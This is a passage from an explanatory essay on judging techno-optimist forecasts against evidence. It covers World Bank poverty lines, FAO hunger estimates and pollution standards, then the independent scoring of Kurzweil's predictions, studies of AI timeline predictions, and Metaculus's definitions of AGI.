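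The Bank argues that the line still means what it meant in 1990, which is poverty by the standards of the poorest countries. That is reasonable for comparing countries today, but it makes it hard to judge a promise with a deadline. Sherwood News points out that the line was $1.25 in 2015, when the United Nations set its goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030. Only part of the rise since then is inflation, so a person could escape poverty as the UN defined it in 2015 and still be poor under the present definition. The method would also stop working if the promises of abundance came true, because there would be no low-income countries whose national lines could be used to calculate a median.

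The two institutions also define the end of extreme poverty differently. The UN goal is to eradicate it for everyone. The World Bank's target is to bring it below 3 per cent by 2030, which would leave up to about 250 million people in extreme poverty. Neither is likely to happen on time. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, or one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026. The rate has not changed since 2019, and without faster growth in income per person, the number of people in extreme poverty will rise by 2030.

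It would be hard to tell when the last person had escaped extreme poverty. For the same year and the same line, the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) gives 826 million, 15 million more than the Bank, because it uses an earlier version of the data. Survey coverage is also poorest in the region where most of the extremely poor live. Figures that the World Bank (2025) published with the new line show that recent surveys covered only 49 per cent of the population of sub-Saharan Africa, where about two thirds of the extremely poor lived. Statisticians would have a better chance of recognising when the world had reached the less ambitious target of 3 per cent.

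### One growth rate, two end dates

The World Bank also publishes a line of $8.30 a day, based on the national lines of upper-middle-income countries. The choice of line makes a large difference in India. Mukherjee (2026), in *India's poverty rate seen falling by 2.1% to 12.1% by 2028*, reports that 2.6 per cent of Indians lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2023, but about 80 per cent lived on less than $8.30. The 2.6 per cent figure already met the Bank's target for extreme poverty.

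A simple model shows what this does to a date. Suppose that incomes follow a lognormal curve, a common approximation with many modest incomes and a long tail of high ones. We can choose the curve so that 10 per cent of people live on less than $3.00 a day and 45 per cent on less than $8.30, which is close to the Bank's figures for 2026. The person at the 3rd percentile, who is poorer than 97 per cent of humanity, then lives on about $1.77. If every income grows at the same rate, poverty falls to the 3 per cent target when this person reaches the line:

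years = ln(line / 1.77) / ln(1 + growth rate)

The table uses growth after inflation. It includes a $30 line, which Our World in Data describes as roughly the national poverty line in the United Kingdom and many other rich countries.

| Line | Years to the 3% target at 2% growth | Date | Years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 27 | 2053 | 3 |
| $8.30 | 78 | 2104 | 8½ |
| $30 | 143 | 2169 | 16 |

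The end dates for the World Bank's two poverty lines are 51 years apart, although both are calculated from the same people, incomes and growth. The gap depends only on the growth rate and the ratio of the lines, so a different starting distribution would move both dates but leave the gap unchanged. Development News Magazine's *Ending Poverty for Half the World Could Take More Than a Century* (2024) describes an even longer wait, which the Bank calculated for an earlier version of the higher line.

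Requiring zero poverty makes an even bigger difference. In this model, it would take about 225 years at 2 per cent growth before fewer than one person in the world was below $3.00. The extreme end of a lognormal curve is too unreliable for that figure to be taken literally, but it illustrates how long general growth takes to reach the very poorest.

At 20 per cent growth, however, the Bank's two dates are less than six years apart. If Amodei's dream scenario came true and everyone shared in it equally, people could roughly date the end of poverty without choosing a poverty line. His figure is for whole economies, so growth per person would be a little slower. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026), by a World Bank economist, puts population growth in countries with high extreme poverty at nearly 2.5 per cent a year, which would reduce 20 per cent growth to about 17 per cent per person.

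The assumption that everyone shares equally is much less safe, though the Bank's statisticians also make it when they estimate incomes for years without a survey. After oil companies began large-scale production in Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, output per person grew more than tenfold in about fifteen years. Yet a national survey in 2006 still classified about three quarters of the population as poor.

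Some economists think the lowest poverty line is no longer useful. Pritchett, in *Why “poverty” at low-bar poverty lines can no longer be the goal*, argues that a "dollar a day" was always unreasonably low, and that very few people in most developing countries now live below it. The World Bank would answer that hundreds of millions of people still live on less than $3.00 a day, and that a higher line would draw attention away from them. Both can be right, because Pritchett is concerned with what development should aim for and the World Bank with who needs help first.

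### Poverty that growth cannot end

All these lines are absolute, meaning their purchasing power stays the same as incomes grow, unless someone revises them. Many rich countries instead measure relative poverty. The European Union, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median in their country.

Suppose that a poor household has $50 a day and the median household has $100. If the relative poverty line is 60% of the median, it is $60, and the poor household is below it. If robots make everyone ten times as rich, the poor household has $500, the median is $1,000 and the line is $600. The poor household can now buy things that only the rich could afford before, but it is still below the line by the same proportion. Relative poverty ends only if the incomes of the poor move closer to the median.

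Kurzweil would probably call this inequality, not poverty. He has a point, because a person with $500 a day is not short of food or shelter. But some needs depend on what other people have. Where nearly every employer expects applicants to have a smartphone and every bank has closed its branches, someone without a phone is excluded in a way that nobody was in 1980. Even absolute poverty depends partly on what others have, because the $3.00 line rises when poor countries decide that a decent life requires more.

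### Counting hungry people

The official measure of hunger is the prevalence of undernourishment, the share of people who do not regularly get enough energy from food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has tracked it since the 1970s. UN News (2026) reports the latest estimate as 645 million people in 2025, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022. About 309 million of them live in Africa, which for the first time has more hungry people than any other region.

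For each country, FAO estimates the average food energy available per person, how unequally people consume it, and the minimum that an average person needs for a healthy weight and light activity. From these estimates, it calculates the share of people whose intake is below the minimum. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary country where people need at least 1,800 kilocalories a day. "Spread" is the typical difference between one person's intake and the average.

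| Average food energy per day | Spread | Share undernourished |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 kcal | 25% | 15% |
| 2,640 kcal, a tenth more | 25% | 8% |
| 2,400 kcal | 20% | 9% |
| 2,640 kcal, a tenth more | 35% | 17% |

Producing a tenth more food roughly halves hunger if everyone gets a tenth more. Sharing the original amount more evenly reduces hunger nearly as much. But if most of the extra food goes to people who already eat well, as in the last row, hunger can rise.

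FAO reports undernourishment rates below 2.5 per cent only as "less than 2.5 per cent", because its method is too imprecise to give exact figures. If every country reached this level, up to about 200 million people could still be undernourished, and the official figures could not show when the number reached zero. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the world rate would reach 2.5 per cent in about 2045. This is a poor forecast, because those years were partly a recovery from a sharp rise in hunger during the pandemic, but it shows that hunger could fall to FAO's reporting limit in Kurzweil's chosen year without a singularity.

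The yearly change is also small compared with the error. The previous edition of the hunger report put the number of hungry people in 2024 at 673 million, according to ISAAA's *UN SOFI* (2026), while the 2026 edition implies about 659 million. The revision therefore lowered the 2024 estimate by about 14 million, as much as the number fell from 2024 to 2025.

Energy is only part of a diet, and the same report contains two broader measures. One is based on asking people whether a lack of money or other resources has forced them to eat less, skip meals or go a whole day without food. By this measure, 25.8 per cent of people, about 2.1 billion, were moderately or severely food insecure in 2025 (IISD, 2026). The other is the number of people who can't afford a healthy diet, which *2026 State of Food Insecurity & Nutrition in the World* (World Hunger Education Service, 2026) puts at about 2.7 billion,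 more than four times the number who are undernourished.

The last figure would suit Kurzweil's forecast best, since he predicted cheaper food. The UN agencies estimated that a healthy diet cost an average of $4.46 a day in 2024. Even after allowing for inflation, that is more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3.00 a day, which is meant to cover all needs. Somebody could therefore leave extreme poverty and get enough calories but still be unable to afford a healthy diet.

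### Why are people hungry when there is enough food?

The world's food supply is nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, according to FAO figures. Some of this goes to waste in shops and kitchens, but it is still well above what the average person needs. An overall shortage of food therefore doesn't explain why 645 million people are hungry.

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument of this kind in 1981. In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed two to three million people. Sen found that Bengal had about 5 per cent less food that year than its average for the previous five years, but more than in 1941, when there was no famine. He concluded that many people starved because they could no longer afford food. Wartime spending had driven up prices while the earnings of farm labourers and fishermen lagged behind. Some historians reply that his harvest figures were unreliable and that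 crop disease had caused a larger shortage. Even if they are right about Bengal, his general point holds, because people without money or land can starve when nearby markets have plenty of food.

War can have the same effect more directly. In Sudan, famine broke out in 2024 while the warring sides obstructed food deliveries. ISAAA names conflict and high food prices as causes of rising hunger in Africa and Western Asia. Cheaper food would help families who are short of money, but it would not end hunger in towns where a siege keeps food out.

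Production still matters, because many of the world's hungry people are farmers, and a better harvest gives them both more food and more income. In the 1960s and 1970s, new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests across much of Asia, which lowered prices for people in cities too. AI that bred a hardier kind of sorghum could do the same in Africa. Vertical farms are less promising because they mostly grow salad leaves. Poor people get far more of their energy from cereals, which take a lot of electricity to grow under lamps.

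### Which pollution?

Pollution includes smoke, sewage, lead, plastic, pesticides and carbon dioxide. The end of one source can have a precise date. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, nearly a century after the fuel went on sale in the United States. But lead pollution did not end that month, because lead remains in soil, old paint and water pipes, and workers still release it when they recycle batteries. UNICEF estimated in 2020 that one child in three had a harmful amount of lead in their blood.

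A promise to "stop" pollution could also have very different dates, depending on whether it means ending emissions or cleaning up what has already been emitted. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide in 2045, the amount in the air would stay far above its natural level for centuries unless someone removed it.

Standards for pollution change as well. Fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, get deep into the lungs and contribute to heart disease, strokes and cancer. Until 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a yearly average of no more than 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It then halved the limit to 5, because newer studies had found harm at lower levels. A city with an average of 7 no longer met the guideline, even though its air had not changed. WHO now estimates that 99 per cent of people breathe air that exceeds one of its limits.

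Unlike the change in the poverty line, this change was based on evidence about harm, and the guideline now reflects health risks better. But it would have made the target much harder for a forecaster who had promised in 2005 that cities would meet WHO standards by 2030. A target of zero is unworkable because desert dust, wildfires and sea spray also put fine particles into the air.

New materials can become new pollutants. Manufacturers have used PFAS chemicals in non-stick pans and waterproof clothing since the mid-twentieth century, but the United States set its first national limits for them in drinking water only in 2024. If nanotechnology made goods as cheap as Kurzweil expects, it would probably also spread materials that nobody has yet tested for long-term harm. According to The New Republic, an analogue telephone in the 1960s contained about 10 elements and a modern mobile phone contains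 more than 50, many of which have to be mined and refined.

Ending poverty need not conflict with reducing pollution if the poverty line is set low enough. The World Bank estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5 per cent to global greenhouse gas emissions. Raising everyone to $30 a day with present technology would add far more, so the choice of poverty line also affects how hard it is to reduce pollution.

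### Would abundance make sharing easy?

The New Republic accuses Kurzweil of "anti-politics", because he shows little concern that governments and companies might use new technology to entrench their own power. Extreme poverty gives this objection some force, since more productive machines would not by themselves end conflict or corruption. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption, and seven, including Sudan, Haiti and Afghanistan, suffer from all three.

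Robots could even make some people poorer. The World Bank points out that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. If a machine can do the same work for less than a subsistence wage, that asset loses most of its value. Goods would become cheaper, but a family with no income still couldn't buy them. It would need a share in the machines, or payments from someone who owned them. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since a summary of *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that reducing global inequality "requires deliberate effort".

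Kurzweil replies that enough abundance would make the problem trivial. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, he writes that once energy is very cheap and robots can make most things, fighting over goods will seem "just as silly as fighting over a PDF seems today". He also points to smartphones, which began as luxuries and spread to billions of people without any government deciding to share them out.

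Arithmetic partly supports him. In the income model above, the average extremely poor person is about 90 cents a day short of $3.00. Closing that gap for all 811 million would cost about $270 billion a year in international dollars, or less than 0.2 per cent of world output. In an economy ten times as large, the share would be below 0.02 per cent, and a few generous governments or billionaires could pay for it.

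But 0.2 per cent is already cheap, and the world has not paid it. This is partly because donors would have to find the right people, get money to them in war zones, and do it again every year. Technology can make this easier. In 2020, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to identify poor people for emergency payments. Voters and governments also have other priorities, which greater wealth may or may not change.

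Kurzweil's comparison with a PDF is also less reassuring than he intends. Copying a scientific paper costs almost nothing, yet publishers often charge $30 or more to read one, because the law lets them. If companies owned the designs for printable food and medicine, those products could stay expensive for the same reason. How far abundance reduced poverty would depend on who owned the designs and the machines, and Kurzweil cannot predict that from his curves.

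Anyone can check these promises against official statistics once the person making them has chosen a measure. Kurzweil could say, for example, that by 2045 the World Bank will count fewer than 3 per cent of people living on less than $8.30 a day at 2021 prices. He has not said anything so specific, so in 2045 his supporters could cite the share of people below $3.00 to show that he was right, and his critics could cite the share below $30, from the same surveys, to show that he was wrong.

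## How have past predictions fared when scored?

Kurzweil's dates for the end of poverty and aging are still years away, but the dates for many of his shorter-range predictions have passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019 in some detail. If his critics are right that his predictions are too vague to check, people who try to score these should disagree about the results.

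### Kurzweil's own score

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent. The programmer Dan Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that Diamandis and others have often repeated this figure.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or two. He argued that his book made predictions for decades, not years, and that his critics were further from the truth than he was. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. If that happened, he would lose his bet with Kapor, but he says his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics think such a machine is centuries away or impossible.

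This is a fair answer to someone who said it would never happen, but not much help with dates. In the same essay, Kurzweil says he began studying trends because bad timing causes most inventions to fail. By that standard, an error of a few years matters, since an inventor who launches a product three years before customers want it may well go bankrupt.

Kurzweil's total also changed. Earlier in 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he had told the blogger Michael Anissimov that the book contained 108 such predictions and that 102 of them (94 per cent) were correct or essentially correct. By October he had divided the text into more predictions, and his score had fallen by eight percentage points.

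### Wording that can pass or fail

John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, argued in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal, and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

One prediction was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil marked this essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer, and counted some of these devices as several computers each. He added that chips with two, four or eight cores would soon take the total past twelve. Rennie considered what people actually carried, and asked how many of their devices were networked beyond a phone and its earpiece. Two laptops with eight cores each make sixteen computers if every core counts, but hardly anyone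 had a dozen separate devices.

Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of one another, would be "commonly used". He told Anissimov that many, if not most, chips then in production were of this kind. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a market survey that expected them to make up about 25 per cent of the memory market by 2015, and about 6 per cent of the rest. In his October essay, Kurzweil claimed more narrowly that most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were three-dimensional, and himself cited a forecast that one main type of stacked chip would have 6 per cent of the market by 2015. He was right if "commonly used" means used routinely in at least one industry, but most readers in 1999 would probably have expected more.

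He marked as correct a prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. His examples include a running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole, which fits the prediction well, and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets, which doesn't, because a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket.

Rennie's most useful test case is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. Kurzweil could say he meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of the computer's functions, but such devices were already on sale in 2005. If a prediction is true only when read in a way that was already true when it was made, the forecaster should get no credit for it.

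Other predictions left much less room for argument. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he wrote his review, the fastest machine was nearly eight times slower, and IBM planned to have one that fast running in 2012. One critic called the prediction "laughably wrong" and Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, but both agreed that no supercomputer had reached that speed by 2009.

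Rennie chose which predictions to assess, however, and Kurzweil objects to this kind of criticism. He complains that one commentator listed five failures and only three successes, leaving out nearly all the predictions that had come true. The remedy is for people other than the forecaster to score every prediction or a random sample.

### What independent raters found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised such a test and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forums Less Wrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did. They rated each statement as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false".

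Armstrong published his instructions to raters in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told raters not to mark anything down for being obvious. But he also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous. They had to ask how a reader in 1999 would have understood a word such as "routinely", and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. Each rater received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all rate the same ones. The nine raters made 531 ratings in total.

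A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia rated the same statements, except for one left out by accident. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings.

| Who scored | Predictions for | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | None; 12% "partially correct" |
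| Armstrong's nine raters | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 raters | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

These results only partly support the complaint that the predictions were vague. Raters could reach a verdict nearly nine times out of ten, and 59 per cent of the ratings in the nine-person group were "true" or "false". But the two groups that scored the predictions for 2009 differed by 12 percentage points on the share that was true, and Kurzweil's own figure was about twice the higher of the two groups' figures.

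The 2020 exercise also measured disagreement, using the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. This is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 1.4 if the answers are spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the raters say "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, so raters typically differed by about one step on the scale. They were unanimous on five statements, all false and all about virtual reality or three-dimensional images. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computers were so widespread that lacking one was "rarely an issue" for a student.

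Some statements hardly seemed like predictions. Many raters could not decide whether people now fully recognised that the brain has many specialised regions, perhaps because scientists already knew this in 1999. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, could not tell what a sentence about employees' learning was meant to predict.

Kurzweil could object that volunteers from internet forums might not know how far a technology had spread. Nobody tested whether the volunteers would have changed their ratings after reading his explanations. The futurist Andy Hines, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, quibbled with a few of Kurzweil's verdicts but found them essentially sound. Hines had also graded his own forecasts from the 1990s, and judged 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct.

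### What does a percentage measure?

Even if everyone agreed on the ratings, the percentages would not measure how well Kurzweil predicts the future. Comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* give the example of his predictions that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A rater marked the first statement false and the second true, so one mistaken idea about roads scored 50 per cent.

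Several predictions can also be right or wrong for the same reason. If someone forecasts the speed of laptops, phones and supercomputers, all three forecasts may depend on the same trend in chips. Scoring them separately would then count one good or bad guess three times.

A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but nobody in the discussion could say how to calculate chance for such varied claims. Knowing what other people expected in 1999 would have helped. This comparison is possible for recent AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked many people the same questions about the coming year, so their answers could be compared with one another and with the outcome.

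Kurzweil's score was lower for 2019 than for 2009, which suggests that his forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Some readers think his predictions often come true late, and that most of those for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, he may always be about ten years early, or things may take twice as long as he expects. His 2005 forecast put the singularity in 2045. Adding ten years moves it to 2055, and doubling the wait moves it to 2085. The predictions for 2009 fit both adjustments because he made them about ten years ahead, so a ten-year delay also doubled the wait.

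### The study of 95 AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the middle. If someone named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median. When a forecast was about superintelligence or some lesser form of AI, he kept its date without correcting for the difference.

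These rules are reasonable, but they can assign different dates to people who agree. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably express similar views. Armstrong's method might date the first prediction 100 years ahead and the second only 50, because it treats "within" as a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasters often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 per cent, put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation, that such a date is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute it during their present career. Platt complained of much the same habit in enthusiasts who are always thirty years from success.

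Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. That is a reason for caution about the remaining predictions, but it does not show that they are wrong. A 2006 prediction that human-level AI was twenty years away was a prediction for 2026, and whether it came true depends on the definition of AGI.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also claimed that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

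Armstrong then compared four groups.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but each is small. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected quick success.

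AI Impacts also cleaned the data, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and claims that were not about general AI. This reduced the 95 entries to 65 but left the median date at 2030. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar lengths of time, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the predicted date keeps receding. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. Any collection of published predictions therefore probably makes the field look more optimistic than it is.

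### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Another explanation is that forecasters hope to be saved. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kelly drew on this idea and a similar one from the journalist Joel Garreau to propose a law that favourable predictions about future technology mostly give dates within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly admitted that he had not checked many predictions, and Maes's data have not survived.

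Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against a strict version of the law, in which the predicted date falls shortly before the forecaster's expected death. Kelly's version, which requires only that the date fall before the forecaster dies, does not fit well either. In another count of 65 predictions from the database, 31 dates fell within the forecaster's expected lifetime and 34 after it.

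If people tended to predict that AI would arrive in time to save them, older forecasters should expect it sooner. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and the predicted wait, with a correlation of −0.017, where −1 would mean that the wait fell in a straight line as age rose.

The law may still hold for other technologies. As AI Impacts notes, human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas mind uploading or a singularity might. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so his date for the singularity fits the law only if he lives unusually long. His date for longevity escape velocity fits better, since he would be about 82 in 2030. One case is not enough to establish his motives, and an argument for a date can be sound even if its author hopes it is.

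### How AI 2027 scored its own pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later put the pace nearer 75 per cent.

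We can score a scenario's predicted pace by finding when the scenario reached the world's current level. Suppose a scenario has a test score rising steadily from 40 at the start of a year to 80 at the end, but the real score at the end is 66. The scenario reached 66 after 65 per cent of the year, so real progress was 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

The calculation must follow the shape of the predicted curve. Suppose a scenario had a company's revenue growing fourfold in a year, at a constant percentage rate, but it actually grew 2.46-fold. In the scenario, revenue reached that level after 65 per cent of the year, so the score is 65 per cent. Dividing the actual increase by the predicted one would give 1.46 / 3, or 49 per cent. Because the method changes the score, a scorer should choose it before seeing the results. An overall score also depends on which measures the scorer includes and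 how much weight each gets.

Giving the pace of progress as a percentage of the forecast pace is more informative than a verdict of "essentially correct" because it shows how late things are. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, something due after two years takes about 37 months, and at 75 per cent it takes 32. Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction does fairly well by this measure. He expected a wait of ten years from 1999, and it took about thirteen, which is a pace of 77 per cent.

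Predicting later events from the pace so far assumes that the pace stays constant. In *AI 2027*, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so if that speed-up arrives late, later events could fall further behind. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it overestimated the speed-up for early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The forecasters thought that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of that year.

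Like Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They also chose the measures, but anyone can look up a published benchmark score or revenue figure and repeat the calculation. Self-grading can produce unflattering results when forecasters make specific predictions with short deadlines. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits count half.

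### What makes a prediction possible to score?

A prediction can be scored without a numerical measure if its outcome is clearly defined. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess already had a recognised champion and rules for winning, so his supporters and critics had no reason to dispute whether the prediction came true.

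Even a numerical prediction can be hard to score. Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is a billion times the computing power of all human brains, but researchers disagree about how much computing power one brain has. His figure of 10³⁵ calculations per second for the computers built in a year is much easier to score, once someone has specified what counts as a calculation.

The prediction about three-dimensional chips could easily have been more precise. Kurzweil could have said that at least half of the memory chips sold in 2009 would have stacked circuits, which would have been false. Or he could have said that at least one company would be selling such chips, which would have been true but much less impressive. Instead he wrote "commonly used", which allowed him to defend the weaker claim in 2010 even though readers in 1999 could have understood him to mean the stronger one.

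A grader can leave the same kind of loophole by deciding afterwards what counts as failure. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider's review of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, avoids this by stating what evidence would change each verdict. Supporters of the essay can dispute those conditions now, before they know what the evidence will show. Of the essay's main predictions, the reviewer judged three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

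## Which questions have forecasters put in place of a date for the singularity?

The singularity has no agreed rules like those that made Kurzweil's chess prediction easy to score, so many forecasters now ask about events with an operational definition, which states what someone must observe for the event to count. Instead of a single date, they give a probability distribution, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year. They also ask about several milestones, so that less depends on one disputed event.

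A definition can remove ambiguity and much of the vagueness, while a probability distribution over dates expresses uncertainty. Asking about several milestones helps when people disagree about which event matters. But every definition leaves something out, and what it leaves out strongly affects the dates forecasters give.

### Metaculus's two versions of AGI

The most widely quoted definitions come from two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The easier one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

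- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal for a chatbot that judges cannot tell from a person by text.
- Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. This tests what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
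- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI" and has a harder question about "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the harder question requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can also send images and audio and the judges try to unmask the machine. The system must be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions from many subjects. The fourth criterion is the ability to solve programming problems at the first attempt.

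Neither question requires the system to hold a job, make a discovery or build a better successor, and neither limits what it may cost to run. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a platform has to narrow its target to make a question resolvable. Narrower criteria are easier for a system to meet, so the platform's dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

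The table shows the median forecasts. The figures for July 2026 come from Metaculus's own list of questions.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecasts changed less smoothly than the table suggests. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 when 1,499 people had made forecasts, and July 2032 when 1,741 had.

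Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for general AI moved eight months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later. Because nine months had passed, forecasters still expected weakly general AI, the easier milestone, in about two years. If the medians depended only on how fast AI was improving, they should have moved in the same direction. At least one must also reflect something about its criteria, such as whether anyone will bother to test them.

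### From a date to a distribution

Each of these medians summarises a distribution of possible dates. In late October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) gave the median for the easier question and three points from the distribution for general AI. Forecasters thought there was a 25 per cent chance of general AI by 13 October 2028, a 50 per cent chance by June 2033 and a 75 per cent chance by June 2045.

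That works out at a probability of about 8 per cent a year until October 2028, then 5 per cent a year until June 2033, and 2 per cent a year for the following twelve years. So even someone who fully accepted the forecast should have expected to lose an even-odds bet on any one year. "June 2033" is the point that divides the probability in half, rather than a prediction of that particular month.

A median date can pass without making the forecast wrong. When someone opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the betting site Manifold, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. That day passed, but the forecast had put half the probability on later dates. One needs many questions to judge whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70 per cent likely happen about seven times in ten.

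Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus has a good record by this standard on questions that have been settled. But most of those had short deadlines, and no question about AGI has been settled, so nobody knows whether the skill carries over to AGI questions.

A forecaster can also calculate a distribution from a model. David Roodman's model of world output lets growth vary at random and so gives a range of dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used an approach similar to Kurzweil's, estimating how much computing power would match some feature of the brain and when people could afford it. She replaced his single figure for the brain with a range covering many orders of magnitude. Her median was about 2050, and she has since moved it earlier.

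Cotra treats neuroscience more honestly than Kurzweil does. But critics cited by Sarma and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the brain dominates her result, so readers who start with a different view of the brain have little reason to accept her dates.

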